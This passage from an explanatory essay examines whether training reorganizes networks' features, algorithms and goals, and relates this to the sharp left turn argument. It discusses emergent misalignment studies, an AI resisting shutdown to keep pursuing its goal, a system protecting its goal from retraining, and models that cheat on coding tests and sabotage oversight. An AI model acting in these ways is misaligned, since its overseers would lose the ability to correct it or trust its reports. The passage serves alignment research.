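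Ji and colleagues ran the most demanding test, on bracket matching in Pythia-1B. They used interventions to find a circuit for the task, then measured how steeply the loss rises around the weights of each of the network's 144 heads and MLPs, a quantity closely related to λ, at all 154 checkpoints. Changes in this steepness from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in how much the component mattered to the task. The median correlation was 0.51, but most of it reflected a trend shared by the whole network. Steepness may therefore be more useful for detecting when a network changes than where.

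A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ itself, gave more information about individual components, but it did not track the growth of a component that was already part of the circuit. Ji and colleagues also found that, in a model this large, the standard method of estimating λ moves each weight by several times its own size during sampling, so the estimate no longer describes the neighbourhood of the trained network. If the sampling is restricted enough to preserve the network's predictions, the estimate depends almost entirely on the restriction.

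Pythia-1B learns brackets gradually, so this experiment couldn't show whether the method would catch a sudden transition in a large model. Hoogland and colleagues themselves expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. If they are right, an alarm that depends on clear boundaries between stages may work least well in the models that matter most for safety.

### Are these phase transitions?

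People often use "phase transition" for any curve that stays flat, rises steeply and levels off again. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a phase transition in a model with 3.6 million weights trained on Shakespeare. The evidence is statistics about the words the model produces, such as their average length, so it doesn't show what changed inside the model.

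Critics of developmental interpretability object that nobody has established true phase transitions outside toy networks. A steep curve doesn't require two competing solutions, as the linear network shows. The same could be true of induction heads. An induction head needs an earlier head to mark which token came before, and neither helps much without the other, so both may improve slowly at first and then quickly, as a and b do.

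Defenders reply that there are two kinds of transition. In the Bayesian kind, described above, the favoured region changes as the number of examples grows. In a dynamical transition, the path of training stays near one critical point of the loss (where the slope is zero) and then moves towards another. These are different events because a training run follows a single path rather than covering all possible weights, but the same loss landscape shapes both. According to the defenders, a dynamical transition to a lower loss will usually have a corresponding Bayesian transition if the later solution has the higher λ, which researchers can check by estimating λ for both solutions.

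Researchers have verified this connection in small autoencoders, where Bayesian learning and ordinary training both switch rapidly between ways of encoding the data. For language models it remains a conjecture. λ falls in some of the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found. If the loss also falls, the later solution is better on both terms of the free energy, and there is no trade-off between them that more examples could reverse. Those stages may be real periods of development, but they don't fit the Bayesian account of why a transition should be sudden.

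For predicting how AI systems will behave, whether a change comes with a warning matters more than whether it is a phase transition in the strict sense. The linear network has no competing solutions, so its change doesn't qualify, but it still improves steeply after a long plateau. A true phase transition could also be harmless, or predictable from a good measure of progress.

### What a jump in a benchmark shows about the internals

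Pythia-1B's final score on the bracket task shows how little we can learn from a benchmark score. At positions where the next token should be a closing bracket, the model predicts the right one only 59.5% of the time. But 77% of its errors are opening brackets, which would also be legal at most of these positions. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time. A little fine-tuning to close brackets instead of opening new ones might raise its score a great deal without changing how it tracks which bracket is open.

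A jump in a benchmark score shows that the outputs have crossed the benchmark's threshold. To find out whether the model improved suddenly, a researcher should first score the same outputs with a continuous measure and then test intermediate checkpoints. If she has only two released versions of the model, she can't tell a sudden change from a gradual one, because months of training may separate the versions.

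A jump that survives these checks could still come from new features, a changed readout, a new algorithm or the growth of an existing circuit. Distinguishing these causes would require testing whether a description of the earlier checkpoint's internals still fits the later one.

The jump in test performance can also come later than the internal change. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the new circuit formed well before the test loss dropped. A developer who tested the network at epoch 9,000 would have found it about as bad at new problems as at epoch 2,000, and could easily have concluded that nothing inside had changed.

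## What would it mean for a network's goal representation to change?

Someone who says that training changed a network's goal representation (the internal state that makes it pursue an outcome) could mean any of four things. Take the imaginary writing assistant whose representation of whether a report is accurate controls which words it selects:

1. Relocation: the assistant still aims at accuracy, but encodes it along a different direction or in a different layer.
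2. Reinterpretation: the same state still controls its choices, but refers to something else because the assistant's model of the world has changed. Perhaps it used to count a report as accurate if the report agreed with the official record, and has since learned that the record can be wrong.
3. Takeover: the assistant represented both accuracy and the editor's approval all along, and approval now controls its choices.
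4. Consolidation: at first the assistant represented no outcome at all. It had habits, such as copying figures exactly, which together tended to produce accurate reports. Later it represents an outcome and works out which words will bring it about.

Relocation does not change the assistant's aims, but the other three kinds of change can affect what it does. A researcher who had found the accuracy state in an early checkpoint could distinguish the four kinds by editing that state in a later checkpoint.

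| Event | Effect of editing the old state in the later checkpoint | What else she would find |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | little or none | another state that is active in the same situations and now has the old state's effect |
| Reinterpretation | choices still change | the state is active in different situations |
| Takeover | little or none | a state for another outcome, also present in the early checkpoint, now controls choices |
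| Consolidation | no old state to edit | a state that encodes an outcome, only in the later checkpoint |

### When the world model changes

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the classic account of reinterpretation. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

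De Blanc worked through a much smaller crisis. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

To carry the goal over, de Blanc looked for a map φ that gives, for each new square, the probability that it corresponds to each old one. A good map lets either model stand in for the other. If you translate a position into the old model, predict the result of a step there and translate back, you should get what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. A computer search for the best map gave this result:

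| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

The value of a new square j is then

new value of j = sum over old squares i of φ(i, j) × old value of i

Square 5 gets a value of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still heads for the right end. This case is easy because the goal is at a landmark. If the goal had been to stand on the old square 2, the same map would give the new squares values of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, and the agent would count reaching the middle of the corridor as about half a success. The search also found different maps depending on where it started. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

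A trained network has no separate step for translating its goal into new concepts. Further training changes both its concepts and how it uses them at the same time, and nothing guarantees that the old goal will keep a sensible meaning. How much this matters probably depends on the goal. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes learning that a particular dog exists from ceasing to believe in dogs as a category, and only the second kind of change threatens a goal about dogs. Its example is a system that accepts human correction until its model of the world no longer contains human beings. The essay predicts that everyday concepts like "dog" will stay recognizable as systems improve, because the features people use may already be the best way to identify a dog, but that concepts in physics and mathematics will become alien. Concepts like "harm" and "consent", which developers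 would most like to rely on, don't fit clearly into either group.

### Two goals in one maze network

Researchers need to find a goal in a network before they can ask whether it has changed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The network was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

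Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided, they predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". So the network seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze helps determine which one it follows.

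The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. Eleven of them are active where the cheese is. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. The preferred move changed in 11% when the replacement activations came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. The researchers could often send the network to a chosen spot, past the real cheese, by raising a single activation out of 32,768. But moving the actual cheese steered the network better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

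These channels come close to being a goal representation, since they encode a place and cause the network to go there. But they may only register where a visible object is, and the network may approach it without representing reaching it as an outcome. The experiment also used a single finished network, so it doesn't show a goal changing during training, though it does show that a network can contain two competing goals, which is necessary for one to take over from the other. Further training could shift the balance between them without creating anything new.

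### Emergent misalignment

In language models, the best evidence of takeover comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On questions unrelated to code, the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

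In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on 44 test questions, then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model's answers became misaligned.

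Ten features had the strongest effects. The most powerful, labeled "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model tested from every aligned one.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. A malicious or reckless character makes bad advice more probable, so amplifying that character reduces the loss on the fine-tuning data. The same character behaves badly on other subjects, so the model does too. If they are right, something the model already represented took over. This explanation fits how easily they reversed the damage. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and training on a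 similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

The method favours this explanation, however, because a dictionary learned from pretraining text can show that an old feature has grown stronger but has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning creates. Nadaf tried to find the relevant structure without looking at any misaligned model. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

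Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the misalignment by blocking that learning. In Nadaf's runs on the code data, the educational version produced at least as much misalignment as the insecure one, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. All his results come from one model.

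Other work also suggests that the ingredients of emergent misalignment exist before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning can predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak characters in four open models. Amplifying single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they retrieved stories about villains and domination.

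### One villain or several?

Researchers disagree about whether models that become misaligned all undergo the same internal change. One test compares their misalignment directions, each computed by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that these directions were very similar across models trained on different bad datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

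*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that this holds only for datasets in similar formats. In an OLMo model with 32 billion weights, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it increased them to 15.28%.

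Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they had instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. Across four models, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and how evil the answer was came to −0.75. For the instructed models the average was −0.08, though the correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

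That is good evidence against a single harmful persona that takes over in every context. It is compatible with several personas that are each active in some contexts, and the OpenAI results also suggest this, since different datasets activated different sets of the ten features. It may also be that no persona takes over. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift of the assistant towards harmful characters from a breakdown in the model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in character as other personas. If the assistant still became harmful, the breakdown couldn't be the whole cause.

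The change can be abrupt. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their runs. In one run of the larger, DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment hardly differed from the secure copy's until step 8 of 40, then got sharply worse. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. With only about eight checkpoints per run, though, they couldn't tell whether the drop was sudden or a fast but gradual decline. The internal change may also start before any misbehaviour. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

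### Does a language model have a goal to change?

A persona is a character with fairly consistent traits, not a goal representation. A character can recommend robbing a bank without trying to get a bank robbed. These experiments therefore show a takeover of dispositions, which is also a takeover of goals only if the dispositions include aiming at outcomes.

Some authors doubt that language models have goal representations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces values to the needs of living things, which have to take in resources to maintain themselves. A language model learns about values from text and human feedback and has no such need, so the paper concludes that AI doesn't value its own survival or growth at the expense of others. It also argues that values are too complex and implicit for any single utility function to express.

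The argument about origins is a reason not to assume that a language model wants to survive, but it is not a reason to doubt that a model can represent an outcome and act to bring it about. A maze network has no metabolism either, and its channels still steer it to the cheese. The argument about complexity is stronger. If a model's values consist of many context-dependent tendencies, it may have no single state that we could call a goal.

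Reinforcement learning, which developers now use a lot, rewards a model for achieving outcomes. Wang and colleagues found that models they trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although they scored zero on the main misalignment test. This behavior looks like the pursuit of an outcome, but a collection of bad habits could also produce it.

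To find out, a researcher could adapt the maze experiment by looking for a state in a coding agent that encodes "the tests pass", changing it to encode "the program runs fast", and putting the agent in unfamiliar situations where the new outcome requires different steps. If the agent takes those steps, it has a goal representation. If only its tone or style changes, the researcher has found a disposition. Until an experiment like this succeeds, we can't rule out that language models have no goals for training to relocate, reinterpret or replace, and that consolidation is the only one of the four events that could happen to them.

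### Would an explicit goal inherit the old ones?

Mikhail Samin, in *Sharp Left Turn*, argues that consolidation would probably not preserve whatever the network had been aiming at. His argument has four premises:

1. Early in training, a network is a loose collection of heuristics that together roughly pursue some goals.
2. A more coherent agent would perform better, so training leads towards one.
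3. The coherent agent stores its goals in a different way from the heuristics.
4. Agents with many different goals would perform equally well, so training doesn't select for the old goals.

Samin describes two ways this could happen. The heuristics that are best at achieving goals could gain influence with each update and bring their own goals with them. Or a coherent agent could form alongside the heuristics and then replace them, as the new circuit replaced memorization in grokking. He adds that he hasn't worked on the problem and doesn't understand it well.

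The maze network supports the first premise, at least for small agents, because it has two competing goals and its surroundings influence which one it follows. In support of the second, Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that any process that selects systems for success creates pressure for them to become more coherent. That pressure doesn't guarantee coherence, but in one clear case reward did produce something more like an agent.

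That case is the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had no built-in game simulator or search procedure. They trained probes to read from the network whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the researchers made the network wait before its first move.

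They also built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to make the network represent the long route as its plan. Edits to the network's own path made it take the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's path did so in 56% to 81%. Random edits of the same size worked much less often. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out the planning procedure in a similar network. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can form.

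The network learned to plan during training. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million moves, the better the probes could read a plan, the more the network's performance improved with extra computation time. But the edits changed only the network's plan for reaching an outcome. Its goal was presumably to get the boxes onto the targets both before and after it could plan, though nobody checked whether the planner's goal matched that of the earlier heuristics.

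The third premise has the least evidence. In grokking, the new circuit was separate from the memorized solution, but neither had a goal. Emergent misalignment suggests the opposite, because fine-tuning seems to have used characters the model already represented instead of building new ones. If a planner likewise took its target from the network's existing representation of accuracy, it would inherit at least part of the old disposition. But a few dozen or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning change a network far less than the training that turns it into a planner.

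To see why the third premise matters so much, suppose the reward R depends on how capable the agent is and on the weights g that store the content of its goal. If every goal leads to the same behaviour during training, then

∂R/∂g = 0

This could happen because the goals coincide in training, as reaching the cheese and reaching the corner nearly did, or because the agent represents that it is in training and seeks reward as a means to its other goals. Either way, the reward doesn't push g towards the old goals or away from its present value. The old goal can survive if the new agent reads its goal from the weights that already held the old one. Otherwise, the new agent's goal is whatever the other weights happen to contain. The fourth premise therefore leads to Samin's conclusion only if the third is true.

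Researchers could test the third premise by training a small agent that learns to plan, like the Sokoban network, in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. At each checkpoint, they would move the cheese elsewhere and record whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner, first when it relied on heuristics and later when it planned. If the planner kept the heuristics' preference across many random seeds, a coherent agent would have inherited its goal from its earlier heuristics, at least in mazes.

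### Would a system protect its goal?

In a 2022 post, *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, Thane Ruthenis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if developers can give a system a sufficiently safe goal before its capabilities take off, that goal should last. A system that understands its own training has a reason to stop the training from altering its goal, because with a different goal it would do less to achieve its current one. Ruthenis also draws an analogy with human evolution.

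He doesn't claim that this makes alignment easy. Nobody knows how to specify a safe goal or how to install it, and he thinks that training for good behaviour alone would shape the behaviour but not the goal. He also expects the system to reinterpret its goal, working out what it means as its understanding of the world improves, and he lists this as an unsolved problem.

Ruthenis starts with a system that already has an explicit goal, whereas Samin asks where that goal comes from. Both could be right about different stages, since a collection of heuristics has no single goal to protect and may not understand that training threatens one. They disagree about the stage in between, when a system has a partly coherent goal and knows that training could change it. A system that wants to keep its goal at that stage can do so only if it controls how training updates its weights.

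Ruthenis concedes that a system with roughly human abilities might fail at this and let training shift its goal, or might misunderstand what it really wants and make the mistake permanent. One commenter objected that making a system more powerful requires making its preferences more coherent, which may scramble them. Another asked whether any specific human values had persisted. In a reply that appears to be his, Ruthenis said he no longer held the claim as strongly, because even two people alive today might end up with different goals if each combined their values into one consistent goal.

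## Which of these changes does the sharp left turn argument need?

The weakest form of the sharp left turn argument needs none of the four kinds of reorganization. It assumes that an AI becomes able to do far more than it could during training, and that its developers could control it only because its options were limited. People who hold stronger versions expect the AI's goals to change, interpretability tools to stop working, or everything to happen too fast for anyone to react. Each of these requires a different change inside the network.

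### The argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made the argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without any training for its most impressive feats. He points out that humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Once an AI generalizes this well, he expects its alignment to prove shallow.

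His explanation is that an AI learns the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different training tasks. A simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every fact about sharing out apples. An AI that gets close to thinking this way therefore tends to end up doing so fully. But the structure doesn't determine what the AI uses this thinking for, and nothing equally strong pulls that purpose towards what the developers want.

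Soares imagines a team that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly, so the team concludes that alignment is easy. When the AI then takes the sharp left turn, what it learned about reasoning carries over to new domains, but its willingness to be shut down doesn't, because an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on.

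A later breakdown by other alignment researchers separates the threat into three claims, with two optional additions:

- Claim 1: capabilities generalize far, so the AI performs well in many domains for which nobody trained it.
- Claim 1a (optional): they generalize in all these domains at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): they do so in a sudden transition and not continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition.
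- Claim 3: humans can't prevent or correct this, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't find a solution.

None of these claims is about the inside of the network. Even claim 2 could be true whether the AI gets its new abilities from a new mechanism or from more of the same one. People bring up internal changes when they give reasons for believing the claims.

### Old motives and new options

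The best-known reason is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors according to their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well they passed on their genes. Our ancestors evolved hunger and sexual desire, which led to surviving offspring in the conditions of the time, but no desire for fitness itself. When humans later became able to understand fitness, they didn't start to pursue it, and they invented contraception.

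Nothing in this story requires a change of motives. Suppose the writing assistant always chooses the report that the editor will like best. At first it can write only sloppy reports and careful ones, and later it becomes able to write a third kind:

| Report | Editor's approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sloppy | 3 | 4 |
| Careful | 8 | 9 |
| False but persuasive | 9 | 2 |

When the assistant has only two options, it writes the careful report, and its developers could easily conclude that it aims at accuracy. When a persuasive false report becomes a third option, the same rule selects it. The state that represented approval before still does, and it still controls the choice. The assistant had to change in some way to become able to write persuasive falsehoods, but the change needn't have involved anything connected with its goal.

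Much of the change in humans happened outside the brain. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, Byrnes (2025) notes that people 100,000 years ago had basically the same brains as we do but had no ice cream, video games or hormonal contraception.

Some writers deny that humans strayed from fitness. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who argue roughly that most people still want children, humanity hasn't died out, and our descendants may yet spread through space. Byrnes replies that the question has no fixed answer. If an imaginary designer had wanted humans to pass on their genes, whether she would be pleased with us depends on details she may never have considered, such as whether an artificial substitute for DNA would count.

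The shutdown example requires slightly more than the contraception story. The AI has to represent an outcome and infer that being switched off would prevent it. If the AI already had that outcome as a goal, only the inference is new. If it had only habits, it must first come to represent an outcome, which is consolidation.

Soares also warns against taking comfort from language models that answer moral questions well. He says that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to expect an enhanced chimpanzee to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness. Similarly, a network can have a feature for what people consider wrong, and a readout of it, without that feature controlling what the network does.

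### Concepts, algorithms and notes

In a second post from 2022, Soares goes through other researchers' plans and explains why he thinks most of them fail to address the problem. One plan is to train a decoder alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, including whether it is contemplating deception. Soares compares this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. Tools built to read the visual cortex keep working well up through the primates. Then one species invents an internal language and abstract concepts, and those tools are little help in reading its thoughts about topology.

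This objection requires new features. If the old features had only moved, the decoder would fail at first, but its developers could retrain it on fresh examples. They can't do that for a concept no human has, because nobody can label the examples. Soares adds that a decoder able to follow such an AI would itself have to be very capable, so its developers would need a way to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

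Stuart Armstrong, whom Soares quotes in the same post, describes how new concepts could affect goals. Suppose an image classifier learns from faces whose expressions always match the words written on them, then sees a smiling face with "SAD" written across it. Its training fits both a rule about faces and a rule about words, and it has to extend its old category somehow. Armstrong expects the same problem when an AI's model of the world becomes more detailed and a simple goal no longer picks out what the developers wanted. In this case, the AI both develops finer features and reinterprets a goal.

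Another possibility in the breakdown is that training discovers a general method of learning that replaces the network's domain-specific heuristics. This requires algorithm replacement in the strict sense, because if the general method only supplements the heuristics, the old description of how the network handles familiar tasks remains true.

Some of the proposed mechanisms do not change the weights. Soares expects many of an AI's gains to come from outside training, just as human knowledge accumulated in culture and textbooks rather than genes. The breakdown includes an AI that writes documents to itself, and one that reads an explanation of step-by-step reasoning and can then do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth. Restricting an AI's memory might not help, since its outputs can affect the world and return as inputs.

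Suppose a language model has written itself a note: "List the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and give the one that is left." It can now find the receiver of the drink by following the note, whatever its circuits did before. The model's weights haven't changed, but a description of how it answers short prompts may no longer explain what it does with its notes. Since no gradient steps caused the change, developers who dislike the result can't undo it by reversing them.

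Claim 1b is only about pace. The usual explanation is that several skills improve steadily while one missing skill holds them all back. If a task requires four independent skills, and a model gets three right 90% of the time and the fourth 1% of the time, it succeeds 0.7% of the time. Raising the fourth to 90% raises the success rate to 66%, with no change in the other three. One candidate for the missing skill is situational awareness, an AI's understanding of what it is and how its training works, which would let it use its existing abilities in new plans.

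Soares endorses interpretability research, but he thinks it would solve the problem only if it succeeded in three ways:

1. The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts after the sharp left turn.
2. The AI's design turns out to be easy to aim at a concept the developers choose.
3. The tools give them a deep enough understanding to do the aiming.

He is sceptical of all three. Only the first depends on whether the network reorganizes. Even a perfect and permanent description of the assistant's approval state wouldn't be enough for the developers to know how to replace approval with accuracy.

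### Two mistaken inferences

The argument draws on so many kinds of change that it's easy to use evidence for one as evidence for another. In *Sharp Left Turn*, Samin compares the formation of a coherent agent to grokking, but he gives other reasons for thinking the agent's goals would change. A longer version of the argument does rely on grokking, citing the analysis of it as evidence that gradient descent can reach a distant, better solution whatever route it takes. It concludes that an AI's goals will probably end up different and stored elsewhere in its weights, but says that nobody knows how general the grokking result is.

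But the network that learned to add had no goal to lose. It also ended up with the algorithm the researchers would have wanted, so this example is mildly encouraging when taken alone.

To conclude that the goal changes, the argument also needs a network that already had a goal, plus Samin's premises that the new agent stores its goal differently and that training doesn't select for the old one. In the addition network, the training examples and weight decay together favoured the right rule. Soares denies that anything comparable favours the right goal, so the argument depends mostly on his free parameter.

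The opposite mistake is to conclude from smooth curves that alignment techniques will keep working. In the comments on Byrnes's review, one reader cites Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining rises with the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, so doubling the accuracy would take about a million times as much. The reader argues that if each new model is therefore only about 10% more capable than the last, alignment techniques that work on one model should also work on the next. The reader allows that self-improving AI systems could change this.

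The inference may be sound for two neighbouring models, but 25 steps of 10% compound to a nearly elevenfold increase. It also relies on the assumption that a small change in capability means a small change in how the network works. But in the addition network, most of the new algorithm formed while the test loss stayed flat. The argument needs two further premises. The first is that whatever a technique relies on changes no faster than the scores do. The second is that developers retest the technique on every model in a way that would reveal a failure, which may be hard to do if a model can tell when it is being tested.

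Byrnes replies that his sharp left turn doesn't depend on how fast the change happens. Humans got from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them bigger brains or better training data. An AI that could learn this way would have gained a new ability even if the change took years.

### What the critics dispute

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human capabilities grew quickly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only their slowly changing genes carry over. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000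 times as fast as biological evolution.

According to Pope, AI developers have no such reserve. They already use most of their computing power to train one big model, and each leading model uses far more than the one before. Inheriting everything the previous model learned would therefore help a new model much less than culture helped humans. Pope thinks progress could still speed up sharply if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data. But he expects the speedup to be less abrupt than the human takeoff, to allow time for experiments, and not to bring sudden gains in every domain at once. He therefore disputes claims 1a and 1b.

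He also disputes claim 2. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, and doesn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. Some techniques would need adjusting, and he suggests testing random pairs of techniques and advances to find out how much. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary progress. But most of the advances on his list are ways of training or running similar models more efficiently, such as storing numbers in 8 bits, so they provide little evidence about an AI that has started to learn in a different way.

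Pope is optimistic about techniques that shape behaviour, but he makes a major exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure. He says that different kinds of network need different interpretability tools and probably have different circuits. So he doesn't dispute that networks can develop new features or replace their algorithms, and his exception suggests that he expects some of these changes.

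On goals, Pope objects that each person learns from scratch, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs on different data rather than the same system in new surroundings. If so, the human case isn't an example of a trained system's motives failing in a new environment. The objection doesn't apply to the writing assistant, which keeps the same motive throughout. It also doesn't show that an AI's goals would survive, and Pope considers AIs that refine their own training data a riskier case, because feedback could lead them away from human values.

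Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and offers a different story. A designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful way of learning and some innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food. She checks that they do well in Africa, then leaves them alone. When she returns, they are playing video games indoors and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

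Byrnes thinks the difference came from humans having three abilities together. They generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Byrnes thinks Pope considers how widely humans share ideas but leaves out selection and accumulation. To Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the transition to AIs that have all three abilities. In 2025 he judged that publicly available models didn't yet have them to any significant degree.

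Byrnes's version doesn't require a sudden change, and he would bet on a transition longer than a single training run. Developers could bring it about by training a new network from random weights with a better method, in which case no existing network would have reorganized, even if the new one worked very differently. After the transition, Ev's humans keep their drives and their way of learning, but their knowledge and abilities change and, as a result of learning, so does what they care about. Byrnes's argument therefore needs new features and new options, which he expects to produce new preferences. He leaves open whether an AI that can rethink anything would also rethink its basic goals.

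Byrnes also summarizes a more optimistic view, which he attributes to Beren Millidge and Pope, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It's usually easier to know what one wants than how to achieve it. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for instance, but he knows he is against making one. An AI that had learned human preferences could likewise apply them to plans nobody has thought of yet. This is a good reason to expect features that represent human preferences to extend to new cases. To be optimistic about what the AI will do, one must also assume that these features control its choices and will continue to do so as its options multiply.

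### Could it all be one change?

The best reason to speak of a single reorganization is that the changes may be parts of one event. A better way of learning could give the network new concepts, those concepts could change what an old goal refers to, and all of this could look from outside like a sudden gain in ability. Researchers who tested for each change separately might find several small effects and miss the connection between them.

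*Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023) calls something like this diasystemic novelty, in which many shifts in a mind's existing parts add up to a coherent new pattern. Endosystemic novelty fits in beside what is already there. In a language, a new word is endosystemic and a new grammatical construction is diasystemic. In a computer program, adding one function is endosystemic and rewriting the whole code in another style is diasystemic.

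Benson-Tilsen compares diasystemic novelty to a movement in many directions at once, which helps explain why researchers could overlook it. Suppose 10,000 features each shift by 0.01, and each measurement has an independent error of about 0.05. None of the shifts stands out. But together they have a length of

√(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1

so a researcher who knew the overall direction could measure along it and find a change 20 times as large as the error. One who compares features individually would probably report that nothing had happened.

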